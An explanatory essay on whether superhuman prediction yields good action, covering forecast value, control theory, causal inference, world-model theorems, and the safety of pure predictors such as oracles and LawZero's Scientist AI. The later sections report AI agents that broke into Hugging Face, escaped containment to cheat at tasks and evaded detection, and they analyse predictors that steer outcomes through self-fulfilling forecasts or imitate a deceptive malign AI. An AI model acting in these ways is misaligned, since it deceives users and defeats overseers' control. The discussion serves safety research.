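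A forecast also has no value if it never changes the decision. The town should leave when the chance of a hit is above 10%, because the expected loss from staying is then greater than the cost of leaving. A forecaster who can tell days with an 8% chance from days with a 2% chance will get a better Brier score than one who always says 5%, but the town stays either way.

The forecaster with the better score doesn't always give the more useful forecast. Blackwell proved that one forecast is at least as useful as another to every possible decision-maker only if the other is equivalent to a garbled copy of the first, made by adding random errors. When neither forecast is a garbled copy of the other, which one is more useful depends on the decision. Suppose a more cautious weather service sounds the alarm before every hit but also before 30% of misses. If both services state the correct probabilities,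 the cautious one has the worse expected Brier score, 0.043 against 0.032, and the town would be right to prefer the other service. But a second town, where a hit would cost 100, should leave whenever the chance of a hit is above 1%. When the more accurate service sounds no alarm, the chance is still 1.1%, so this town has to leave every time, as it would without a forecast, at a cost of 1. The cautious service would cut that to an average of 0.335.

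### Foresight without control over the storm

Google DeepMind's hurricane model is very good at predicting something nobody can control. The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in 2025. The center's *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) shows that DeepMind's model predicted the paths of that season's Atlantic storms slightly better than the official forecasts at 12 to 72 hours ahead. The model's lead then grew, and by 6 September 2026 it was up to 30% more accurate than the center at five days, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were about as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, an improvement that would normally take about a decade (Google DeepMind, *WeatherNext*, 2026).

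Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025 with winds in the strongest category. Four days before landfall, the center's forecast of the storm's position was off by only 11 nautical miles, according to NOAA, which runs the center. *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025) reports that about three days before landfall, DeepMind's model made forecasters unusually confident that the storm would strengthen rapidly. Officials urged Jamaicans to go to more than 800 shelters, but many stayed where they were, according to Columbia Gorge News. Two weeks after the storm, Jamaica had 45 confirmed deaths and nearly 1.6 million people affected, according to the Pan American Health Organization's *Hurricane Melissa Situation Report #15* (2025).

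Cuba, next in the storm's path, evacuated nearly 700,000 people and reported no deaths. The World Meteorological Organization's *Category 5 Hurricane Melissa hits Jamaica and Caribbean islands* credits the evacuation. The comparison is imperfect because Melissa had weakened by the time it reached Cuba. Still, the imaginary town shows how much evacuation can matter. If only half the residents are willing or able to leave, and costs are proportional to the number of people, the expected cost with a perfect forecast is 0.05 × (0.5 + 5) = 0.275. That is higher than the 0.1875 expected with the imperfect forecast and everyone leaving.

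Better forecasts can also make new actions possible. A town that takes two days to evacuate cannot get everyone out on one day's warning, even if the forecast is certain. An accurate forecast that comes a day earlier can therefore be more useful than a smaller error in one that comes too late.

The National Hurricane Center gives up some accuracy to make its forecasts easier to act on. Computer models' predictions can swing back and forth every six or twelve hours, and a mayor cannot keep ordering and cancelling an evacuation. The center's forecasters therefore shift their predictions gradually until they are sure a change is real. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had a much smaller average error than the official forecast. But James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track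 sooner and more steadily. Someone who saw every run of the model could smooth out the swings themselves, which is part of the forecasters' job.

### How much control an observation can add

In the storm example, people can only get out of the way. For cases where someone can push the system itself around, Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much observing it can help. They measure disorder by entropy,

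*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where the sum runs over the states the system might be in and *p* is the probability of each. A light switch that is equally likely to be on or off has an entropy of 1 bit, and a switch that is certainly off has an entropy of zero. Control means, at the least, reducing entropy, so that the system ends up in fewer of its possible states. If the controller acts blindly, Touchette and Lloyd call this open-loop control, and if it first takes a reading of the system, closed-loop control. Their result is

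Δ*H*(closed) ≤ Δ*H*(open) + *I*,

where Δ*H* is the reduction in entropy and *I* is the number of bits of information that the reading carries about the system's state. Each bit of information can buy at most one bit of order beyond what blind control achieves.

Suppose a controller is trying to turn off a light switch that is equally likely to be on or off, and can either flip it or leave it alone. If the controller can't see the switch, neither action helps, because the switch is still equally likely to be on or off afterward. If it can see the switch, it gains 1 bit of information and can remove 1 bit of entropy by flipping the switch only when it is on. A sensor that is right 90% of the time supplies about 0.53 bits. With that sensor, the controller gets the switch off 90% of the time, which leaves about 0.47 bits of entropy, so it has removed the same 0.53 bits that the sensor supplied.

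The limit depends on which buttons the controller has. If one button turns the light off whatever the switch's position, the controller can remove the whole bit without observing the switch, so information adds nothing. The inequality sets only a maximum, and a controller may fall far short of it if it has too few ways to act. With no buttons at all, it would remove nothing even if it observed the switch perfectly.

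The same two researchers refine the statement in a follow-up, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. The figure for blind control has to be the best it could achieve from any starting distribution, since a reading can put the controller in a situation where its blind actions work better. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that others have extended the analysis beyond entropy to a broader class of cost functions, and also uses information theory to reduce the drag of a turbulent flow along a wall.

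In a chaotic system that multiplies small uncertainties by 2^λ at each step, the bound means that a controller must gather at least λ bits per step to keep the uncertainty from growing. If errors double every two days, that is half a bit a day for each quantity it holds steady, or five bits over ten days. Forecasting ten days further ahead takes the same five bits, because the starting measurements must be 32 times more precise, but the controller can gather its bits as it goes instead of needing them all at the start.

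A low-entropy outcome can still be a failure, though. A heating system jammed at 40°C keeps a room in a very orderly state. Touchette and Lloyd accept that control requires more than reducing entropy, and their bound does not measure whether anyone wanted the result.

### Seeing and doing

In the storm example, the town's decision doesn't affect whether the storm arrives, so the town only needs to know the probability of a hit. But many decisions are meant to change the outcome being forecast, and then an accurate forecast can lead to the wrong action.

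Suppose that half of the patients with some disease have a severe form of it and half a mild form. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. The drug reduces the death rate from 40% to 30% in severe cases and from 10% to 5% in mild ones. Among 1,000 patients, the results are:

| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 120 of 400 die | 40 of 100 die |
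| Mild | 5 of 100 die | 40 of 400 die |
| All | 125 of 500 die (25%) | 80 of 500 die (16%) |

The drug helps both groups, but patients who take it die more often because doctors give it mainly to those who were already in more danger. An insurer who wants to predict deaths, and knows only who takes the drug, should use the death rates of 25% for patients who take it and 16% for those who don't, which are accurate. A hospital manager who banned the drug because of these rates would raise the number of deaths from 205 to 250, or 25% of all patients. Treating everyone would lower the number to 175, or 17.5%.

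The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that keeps the two questions apart. P(death | drug) is the chance of death for a patient whom we see taking the drug. P(death | do(drug)) is the chance of death if someone steps in and gives the drug to a patient regardless of their condition. The first weights the death rates by how common each form of the disease is among those who take the drug, and the second by how common it is among all patients:

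P(death | drug) = 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%

P(death | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%

This calculation works because the records include severity. Without it, the same figures would also fit a case where everyone is equally ill and the drug raises the death rate from 16% to 25%. Even a superintelligence could not tell the two possibilities apart, however many such records it had. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) cites a general theorem that observations alone are almost never enough to answer every question about interventions.

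A superintelligence could also use other evidence, such as knowledge of how the drug acts in the body. It could propose a trial that assigns the drug by coin toss, so that severity no longer affects who gets it, but running the trial would require someone to act. For questions like this one, a system allowed to run experiments can learn things that a better forecaster limited to reading cannot.

### Testing causal forecasts in a game

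Using forecasts to choose policies can lead to the same mistake. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of asking, in 2025, whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. The right answer might be yes only because a bad economy in 2026 would both help the Democrats win and last into the next year. The forecast would then be correct, but it would not help a voter who wanted to protect the economy decide how to vote. Traders cannot bet directly on whether a Democratic win would harm the economy, because prediction markets can pay out only on observed events.

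Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested a way for an AI to better estimate the effect of who wins an election. The AI could include other variables in its forecast, such as the state of the economy before the vote, and compare scenarios that differ only in the winner. It could easily work through the many combinations. At least one company tries something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works.

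A correct causal estimate would depend on choosing the right variables. In the drug example, comparing patients of equal severity gives the right answer. Comparing patients who were equally healthy a week after treatment would hide much of the drug's benefit, because the drug partly caused their health by then. Adding variables can therefore make a causal estimate worse, so the forecaster needs some idea of what causes what before choosing them.

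The institute is using Freeciv, a free clone of the strategy game Civilization, to test how well AIs make causal forecasts. Experimenters can load a saved game, change one decision and play on, as many times as they like. Suppose a city survives in 70 of 100 replays with a wall and in 40 of 100 without one. The wall raises the city's chance of survival by about 30 percentage points, and they can score an AI's causal forecast against that figure.

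The institute has no results yet, and a game with fixed rules is easier to forecast than a country. The experiment might show how much accuracy an AI loses when it moves from ordinary to conditional and then to causal questions. A small loss in Freeciv would be some evidence that good forecasters also make good advisers, and so for premise 2.

### Whether good control requires a model

The idea that acting well requires predicting well has a longer history in mathematics than the question discussed so far, whether a good predictor acts well. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) presented what became known as the good regulator theorem. They hoped it would give brain science a theoretical basis.

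Conant and Ashby's regulator responds to disturbances in a system, and the regulator and the system together determine an outcome. A hunter shooting at a pheasant, for example, has to respond to the bird's angle, the wind and the light. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. They prove that the simplest successful regulator always responds to a given state of the system in the same way.

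To prove this, suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same situation in different ways, with different results. Making one result more frequent and the other less frequent can reduce the entropy of the outcome, so this regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore vary its response to a situation only when the result is the same, which means it could always use one response without changing the result. Conant and Ashby call the resulting table of responses a model of the system.

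They also explain why anticipating a disturbance is better than reacting to it. Nerves in a cow's skin detect cold air, and its body starts making extra heat before its blood has cooled. If the body responded only after the blood had cooled, the cow's temperature would always vary somewhat. Regulation that anticipates disturbances can in principle be perfect.

Critics accept the proof but object to the title. John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) calls it perhaps "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". A fixed table of responses need not contain any knowledge. If a flood barrier keeps a town dry in every storm as long as it stays shut, "keep it shut" is a perfect response to every state of the sea, and the operator could follow it without knowing anything about storms. Conant and Ashby noted that regulators that aren't models might be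 just as successful, though they considered such regulators needlessly complex. The theorem also judges a regulator only by the entropy of the outcome, so an operator who reliably floods the town would qualify as a good regulator.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) tried to rescue the idea in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, starting from the many simple artificial creatures that perform tasks with no apparent model. They proved that if an agent keeps itself or its surroundings within acceptable limits, an observer can always interpret it as having beliefs about its environment that it updates as its senses respond. But the beliefs may be trivial, and the observer partly chooses them. The barrier operator might have just one belief, that the sea is in a state the barrier can handle. Because the theorem covers every good regulator, including those with such trivial beliefs,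 it doesn't show that a successful agent predicts well.

### What a capable agent must know

Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind prove that if an agent keeps making good decisions when its environment changes, it must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The closer its decisions are to the best possible, the more accurate the model has to be.

The storm example shows how the proof works. The town should leave once the chance of a hit is above 10%. Suppose an experimenter can make the storm hit, and tells the town she will do so with probability *q*. If the storm's own chance of hitting is *p*, the total chance is *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*. The experimenter raises *q* until the town decides to leave, which happens when the total passes 10%. If *q* is then about 5.3%, *p* must be 5%. The experimenter can reconstruct the causes of the storm from the town's decisions alone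 by doing the same with other variables, such as the wind and the sea temperature.

The theorem assumes that the agent copes with interventions on every relevant variable and knows which one has taken place. It also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment. Evacuating before a storm and diagnosing a patient meet this second assumption, but treating the patient does not. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to decisions that do affect the environment, and say that the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs.

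Their argument implies that accurate prediction and good action require some of the same knowledge. Suppose a hospital starts giving the drug from the earlier example to everyone. A forecaster who relied on the old records would expect 25% of those who take it to die, but 17.5% would. To stay accurate, the forecaster has to know what the drug does and why the sickest patients used to get it. To keep predicting well while people changed their policies, a superintelligence would need much of the knowledge required to choose those policies.

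*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) is about agents that do affect their environment. In that paper, a "world model" is a table of probabilities, P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), of reaching state *s*′ by taking action *a* in state *s*. The term has become looser elsewhere. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), for example, applies it to video generators, learned simulators, and systems that predict observations and actions together.

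Their environment has a finite number of states, which the agent can see completely. Its rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent receives goals made of up to *n* steps, such as "reach the workshop, then repair the machine". For each goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, so that δ = 0.1 means at least 90% of the best. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch what it does can then recover each probability *P* in the table with an error of at most

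√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

For an agent with δ = 0.1 and goals of up to 101 steps, the error on a probability of 50% is at most about 7.5 percentage points. With 10,001 steps, it falls to about 0.75. For rare events, the error can be larger relative to the probability. At 101 steps, the margin on a 5% risk is about 3 points, so an agent this competent could still estimate the risk at 2% or 8%.

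The method resembles offering someone a choice of bets. Suppose a robot has a 30% chance of opening a stiff door each time it pushes. The experimenter asks it to push 100 times and open the door either at most *k* times or more than *k* times. The robot's first move shows which goal it has chosen. It should choose "more than *k*" when *k* is small and switch to "at most *k*" when *k* reaches about 30. The experimenter can infer the probability from the switching point, whether or not the robot stores a list of probabilities.

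Richens and colleagues tried this on agents in a random artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average, and their error shrank at about the rate in the formula as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The result doesn't apply to an agent that pursues only the immediate outcome of its next action. Such an agent can do this perfectly even if no one can infer the probabilities from its behaviour. The need for a world model comes from goals that take several steps.

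Other researchers have since relaxed some of the theorem's assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose partly at random, as long as δ is below one half. The agent also has to master far fewer goals than in the original theorem. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that an agent can't be good at everything in a world much bigger than itself. A more realistic agent has to model only the parts of the world that matter to its goals, so success in one area doesn't guarantee that it predicts well in another.

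These theorems support premise 1, because a superintelligence that could achieve a wide range of distant goals would have to predict the effects of its own actions well. Richens and colleagues also infer that where nobody can learn an accurate model, no agent can be guaranteed to reach distant goals, and it will have to learn as it acts, only as fast as the world responds.

### Why a model is not enough

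None of this proves premise 2, which is the converse. Every agent of a certain kind has a world model, but something could have a world model without being such an agent, just as a person can know anatomy without being able to perform surgery. Richens and colleagues add that their theorem does not show that an agent uses its model to plan.

A Rubik's cube meets all their conditions for an environment: it has a finite number of positions, the player can see all of it, the rules never change, and any position can be reached from any other. Anyone who has held one can predict with certainty what a given twist will do, so their world model has no error. Most of them still cannot solve the cube, because they cannot find the right sequence of twists among its 43 quintillion positions.

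DeepMind's hurricane model predicts the next state of the atmosphere from the current one, and it has no input for actions. DeepMind trained it on the records of nearly 5,000 storms, none of which anyone could steer. As the meteorologist Michael Lowry explains in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), the model works from patterns in past weather and does not rely on the equations of physics. If engineers found a way to weaken hurricanes, we couldn't tell from the model's excellent record whether it could predict the effect.

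Richens and Everitt prove that one can, in principle, use an accurate causal model to work out a nearly optimal decision for any given goal, which partly supports premise 2. But the goal, the search for a plan, and the means to carry it out must come from something other than the model. A superintelligence would presumably be good at the search, since it would be good at nearly all intellectual tasks. Acting well would then depend on its ability both to plan and to predict, and it would still need a goal and some way of affecting the world.

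*From Prediction to Action*, by Tanmay Gupta of the Allen Institute for AI, gives a longer list of what today's systems need in order to act, including lasting memory, the ability to stay focused on a goal over a long period, tool use, and responsiveness to feedback from people. Developers have gone furthest in adding these features to coding systems. Early coding models predicted the rest of a line, and a programmer decided whether to keep it. A modern coding agent takes a description of what the program should do, searches the existing code, makes its changes, runs the tests and returns a working result.

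## Whether a system built only to predict could be dangerous

Developers turned models that predict code into coding agents by adding tools, memory and feedback. They could instead leave these out and build a pure predictor, a system that only outputs forecasts and has no goal for what happens in the world. If asked whether a bank would fail, it would give a probability and do nothing else. Writers on AI risk call such a question-answering system an oracle, and some have hoped it would offer much of the benefit of a superintelligence with little of the danger.

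A system built only to predict could be dangerous in four ways. It might have to steer toward particular outcomes to predict well. Its forecasts might change the events they are about. Someone might use it to choose actions. Or it might produce, on request, a text that only a dangerous agent would write.

### Whether good prediction requires steering

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no one could build a trustworthy superintelligence that only predicts, because good predictions take work. To make one, a physicist may have to design an experiment, start building the apparatus, realise it needs stronger magnets and change the plan. Even deciding what to think about next takes some strategy. Another page on the same website, *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, adds that a system trained to predict well would probably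 end up caring about other things too.

The review in Reason accepts that some predictions require experiments, but concludes only that a system unable to experiment will miss them. A weather model that could run experiments would be more accurate than one that couldn't, but it still would not control the weather. The reviewer's complaint about the definition of intelligence also applies here. If intelligence includes steering by definition, a pure predictor doesn't count as intelligent, even though it might forecast better than anyone alive.

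A predictor that cannot run experiments will be less accurate on some questions. Suppose two theories fit all past data equally well, but a new drug has a 90% chance of working under one and a 10% chance under the other. A predictor that cannot test the theories should predict 50%, for an expected Brier loss of 0.25. If an experiment showed which theory was right, the expected loss would fall to 0.09. The predictor would be just as accurate without experiments on questions that existing data already settle, and people can always run the experiment themselves and give it the results.

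Choosing what to think about is harder to hand over to people. The AI forecasters that match human professionals decide which web pages to open and when to stop reading, which is steering on a small scale. DeepMind's hurricane model makes no such choices and still outperforms human forecasters, but it learned from thousands of similar storms. A system forecasting the results of new science would have much more to plan. Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right that a superhuman general predictor would have to steer its own reasoning, but that doesn't mean it would steer anything else. A chess program directs a search through millions of positions without developing goals outside the game. Nobody knows whether training a system to plan its reasoning well would also give it wider goals.

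Reason's reviewer is less convincing in saying that existing language models predict without steering, and that the parts of AI agents that plan and set goals rely on traditional techniques that people can inspect. Developers now train the models themselves by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to how well it does at a task. ChatGPT may predict that a dirty joke ends in a swear word and still steer towards a different punchline, because its developers trained it not to swear.

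In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, as OpenAI disclosed and The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes other recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat at a task and tried to avoid detection. These systems began as text predictors but no longer only predict, so anyone who wants a pure predictor now has to build one deliberately.

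### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A system that only makes predictions can still affect the world when people believe those predictions and act on them. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues named this effect in machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020), though sociologists had been writing about self-fulfilling prophecies since the 1940s.

Suppose a bank's customers trust a forecaster. If it announces a 5% chance that the bank will fail this month, nearly everyone leaves their money there, and the chance really is 5%. If it announces 95%, customers queue to withdraw their savings, and the chance is 95%. If it announces 50%, enough customers worry that the chance becomes 50%.

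| Announced chance of failure | Actual chance after the announcement | Expected Brier loss | Expected logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.0475 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.0475 | 0.20 |

All three forecasts are accurate, but a system that optimizes only its score does better with either extreme and has no reason to prefer the one at which the bank survives. Here a forecaster can reduce the term *p*(1 − *p*) in its expected loss by making the outcome more certain, without learning anything.

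The forecast with the best expected score may be inaccurate. Suppose that announcing a 100% chance of failure makes failure 97% likely. The expected Brier loss is then (1 − 0.97)² + 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.03, which is lower than the 0.0475 for the accurate forecast of 95%. *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that when forecasts influence outcomes, the report with the best expected score generally differs from what the forecaster believes will happen once the report is out.

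Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a company that builds a machine to predict everything. Its developers train it to minimize its errors, and people act on its predictions. One character worries that it will learn to make self-fulfilling prophecies, while others doubt that a machine with no plans could manipulate anyone.

A forecaster can arrive at a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy without planning to. Suppose a system publishes the chance that each of several hundred similar banks will fail, then changes its next forecast to match the share that failed. It forecasts 60%, which frightens customers, and 70% of the banks fail. It then forecasts 70%, 85% fail, and the forecasts keep rising until they settle at 95%. If it had started at 40%, it would have drifted down to 5%. Perdomo and colleagues call a forecast that settles in this way performatively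 stable, and distinguish it from the forecast that scores best once its own influence is taken into account. They prove that repeated retraining settles at a stable point if the forecasts' influence is weak enough. A system that searches for the best-scoring forecast is steering outcomes, while the one that drifted to 95% has no goal, but the banks fail in both cases.

A forecaster can make its own prediction come true only if it can influence the outcome. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match. A supporter watching at home can't affect the result. Neither can a language model during training if it learns only from text written before it existed, because its outputs can't change that text. A forecasting system whose developers reward it for correct predictions about future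 events can influence those events, but only weakly as long as few people act on its forecasts. A superintelligence that people trusted could influence them very strongly.

The incentive disappears completely when a model predicts its own output, but this is not reassuring. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that whatever the model then says is a correct prediction of what it would say. Accuracy no longer constrains the answer, so it is very hard to guarantee anything about what the model will do.

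### Taking away the incentive

Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) proposed a "counterfactual oracle" in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. After the system answers a question, a random device decides whether anyone will read the answer. If nobody will, the operators lock the answer away, wait to see what happens, and score its accuracy. Answers that people read are never scored. The system therefore does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer, and it gains nothing by predicting a bank failure that would happen only if customers read the prediction and panicked.

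This design has two drawbacks. If the device locks away one answer in a hundred, the operators can learn from only one outcome in a hundred. The answers that people do read also describe a world in which nobody read them. Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of failing if no forecast appears, but publishing "20%" would alarm customers enough to raise the chance to 50%. The oracle would report 20%, and the report would make the bank more likely to fail, even though the oracle has no incentive to manipulate anyone.

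A trainer could try to fix the scoring rule instead. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for yes-or-no questions, if the forecast's influence is limited, some rules bring the best-scoring report as close as one likes to a self-consistent forecast, one that is still accurate after it is announced. They also prove that no rule achieves this for questions with three or more possible answers. Even where such a rule exists, it only secures accuracy, so it need not rule out a forecast of 95% for the bank, which is accurate.

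A further approach is to separate forecasting the effects of an announcement from choosing the announcement. The system answers many questions of the form "How likely would the bank be to fail if you announced *q*?", and something else decides what to publish. In the notation for interventions that Pearl introduced, a self-consistent forecast satisfies

*q* = P(failure | do(announce *q*)).

For the bank, the solutions are 5%, 50% and 95%. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the solution could be chosen without regard to consequences, for instance by taking the forecast that commits least about the future, which is 50%. The bank would then be ten times as likely to fail as it would be with a forecast of 5%. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) allows the program around the predictor to pick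 the solution with the lowest predicted harm, which is 5%, as long as the program's rules are explicit and people can audit them. This seems the better answer, though it is a form of steering. If any forecast would affect events, somebody has to decide which effect to have, and it is safer to make that decision where people can see it.

Sometimes no forecast is self-consistent. Suppose a navigation app displays the chance of a jam on a bridge. If it displays 50% or more, drivers take the tunnel and the real chance drops to 20%. If it displays less than 50%, they take the bridge and the real chance is 80%. Any number the app displays will be wrong by at least 30 percentage points. A superintelligence could not reduce that minimum error with a single public number, however well it understood traffic. In such cases, Bengio and colleagues would have the program publish the forecast with roughly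 the smallest error.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

A system that only predicts can supply most of what an agent needs. In an interview recorded in April 2026, Bengio told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that you can ask an honest predictor how likely each available action is to achieve a goal. The answers, he said, give you a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation.

Suppose a company asks a predictor how likely a rival is to leave the market under three plans. The predictor gives 20% if the company improves its service, 30% if it cuts prices, and 70% if it breaks into the rival's computers and destroys the customer records. A short program that carries out whichever plan has the highest number will choose the break-in. The predictor has no goals and its estimates are accurate, but it becomes part of a dangerous agent when combined with a program that contains only a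 goal and a rule for picking the largest number.

This works for long plans too, if the predictor can answer the right questions. Any position of a Rubik's cube can be solved in at most 20 turns, with 18 possible turns at each step, but someone who knows only what each turn does still has to search for a solution. If a predictor can predict whether a given turn leaves the cube solvable in one turn fewer than before, the user needs at most 20 × 18 = 360 answers to solve it. To give those answers, the predictor must in effect have done the search already. A predictor that is better at questions about distant goals therefore leaves less of the planning to its user.

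Harmless goals can also produce bad choices. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a predictor that forecasts what a camera in a vault will show. Suppose someone wants to keep a diamond in the vault, and a program uses the predictor to find the plan most likely to result in a picture of a diamond tomorrow. Better locks might give a 95% chance, and taping a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens might give 99%, so the program would choose the photograph. Both forecasts are correct about the picture, but the owner cares about the diamond. A wider search makes this problem worse because it is more likely to find unusual plans that make the picture differ from what is in the vault.

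One remedy is to use the predictor to estimate the risk of harm as well. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025, would put a "guardrail" around its predictor. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but the user isn't shown this number yet. The guardrail first compares the chance of harm if the user sees the number with the chance if the user gets no answer. If showing the number would give a 30% chance of harm, far above the permitted level, the system gives no answer.

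A guardrail like this would also stop the company's program from choosing the break-in, provided the company wanted a guardrail. Bengio accepts that somebody could remove it. He told Wiblin that he now thinks a small group using AI to concentrate power is more likely than people losing control of AI by accident, partly because he sees a technical way to avoid the accident. The forum post *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises a less sinister possibility, in which someone asks how to cure cancer and the best answer includes building an agent to work on it.

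The missing premise about goals can therefore come from a predictor's users.

### Predicting a dangerous author

Asking a model for a text can be risky even if nobody carries out a plan. Hubinger and colleagues treat a language model as a predictor of what its developers' data collection would pick up from the internet, so the prompt serves as evidence. If the prompt is the title page of a brilliant research paper, the model infers what kind of world would contain that paper, including who wrote it, and predicts the rest of the text.

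As AI improves, highly skilled work becomes more likely to come from a machine. Hubinger and colleagues note that an exceptionally strong chess game was probably played by a human champion in 1990, but almost certainly by a machine by 2022. When they had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, write an article about the future of AI, the text ended by naming an AI as its writer.

The danger arises if the likeliest author is an AI that wants to deceive its readers. Suppose someone asks for a complete solution to the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, dated one year from now. The predictor gives human researchers a 1 in 1,000 chance of publishing one by then. It also sees a 1 in 100 chance that a malign superintelligence will exist, and a 1 in 5 chance that such a system would publish a convincing fake, which makes 1 in 500 overall. Given that the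 paper exists, the probability that it is a fake is

0.002 / (0.001 + 0.002) = 2/3.

The predictor would most likely write the fake, or its best guess at one. If people had asked for an ordinary paper that humans had a 90% chance of publishing anyway, the same calculation would put the probability of a fake at about 0.2%. The risk is therefore greatest when people ask for work beyond what humans would produce, and such work is the main reason for wanting a superintelligent predictor. The predictor needn't be superintelligent itself. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher, whose advice nobody should trust, trying their best to write what a malign superintelligence would write.

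Hubinger and colleagues propose asking the model to predict the work of humans in a world without advanced AI. If that lowered the chance of a malign superintelligence from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, the probability of a fake would fall to about 0.2% again. But users can give the model only observations, such as a news report that governments have banned AI research, and a clever deceiver could have planted the report. Attaching dates and web addresses to the training data would make such evidence harder to doubt. Hubinger and colleagues admit that without some such remedy, the method is safe only if the future was going to be safe anyway.

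### Scientist AI

Bengio, who won the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has made the most developed proposal for a superhuman pure predictor, called Scientist AI. In September 2026, the governments of Canada and Germany gave his nonprofit, LawZero, 300 million Canadian dollars, according to The Korea Times.

Fornasiere and colleagues describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances" (the actions open to a system), each of which is a matter of degree. Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent but have little goal-directedness and few affordances. Its developers plan to keep it from having goals in two ways.

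A model that learns to continue human writing also learns to write like people who flatter, deceive or fear death. LawZero would therefore label most of the training data as things that somebody said. "The Earth is flat" becomes "this person wrote on this date that the Earth is flat", which is true. The system would treat whether the Earth is flat as a separate, unobserved fact, and estimate its probability from how well it would explain everything else. If someone flooded the internet with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary model would become more inclined to repeat them, while Scientist AI would learn more about the people making the claims. This also bears on the fake alignment paper, because users would ask whether a proposed solution works instead of asking for the text that would follow a promising title.

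LawZero's other safeguard is "consequence-invariance". Developers must never reward, penalise or select a version of the predictor because of what its answers bring about. They train it on a fixed set of data *D*, towards the probabilities that follow from its starting beliefs *P*₀ by Bayes' rule:

*P*(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*).

This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results. It also rules out releasing several versions and keeping the one with the best record, because that could favour a version that had pushed banks to one extreme or the other. The predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own announcements, and developers may add those effects to the data for a later version as ordinary observations.

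A second component proposes hypotheses and arguments, and the predictor estimates how probable each step is. Fornasiere and colleagues do not require this component to be neutral, since a misleading argument does little harm if the predictor is neutral and rejects it. The system also would not run experiments of its own accord, so for the two drug theories it would output 50% and not investigate further.

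According to the forum post on Scientist AI, actively seeking information is the best way to do science, so LawZero will always be behind laboratories that let their systems explore. A second objection in the post is that nobody can learn what causes what without acting or making causal assumptions. Commenters replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes come before effects and that people are usually right when they say one thing caused another. Records of experiments that humans have run would also help. The objection that LawZero will always be behind is harder to answer. Wiblin doubted that Scientist AI could be more capable than ordinary models, because companies would then be investing in it. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition keeps companies to small changes in their existing methods. Bengio and colleagues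 have since published the mathematics, but they leave the experimental tests to future work.

### What remains unproved

Their paper deals with a worry that the two safeguards do not settle. A perfectly trained predictor would be honest, but real training stops short of perfection, and one of the many imperfect predictors it might produce could be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, even behind its guardrail, its answers would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with giving no answers at all. They prove that

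P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*.

Suppose randomly initialised predictors are sorted into groups with similar training losses. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines, and the main question is whether *R* and *C* are small.

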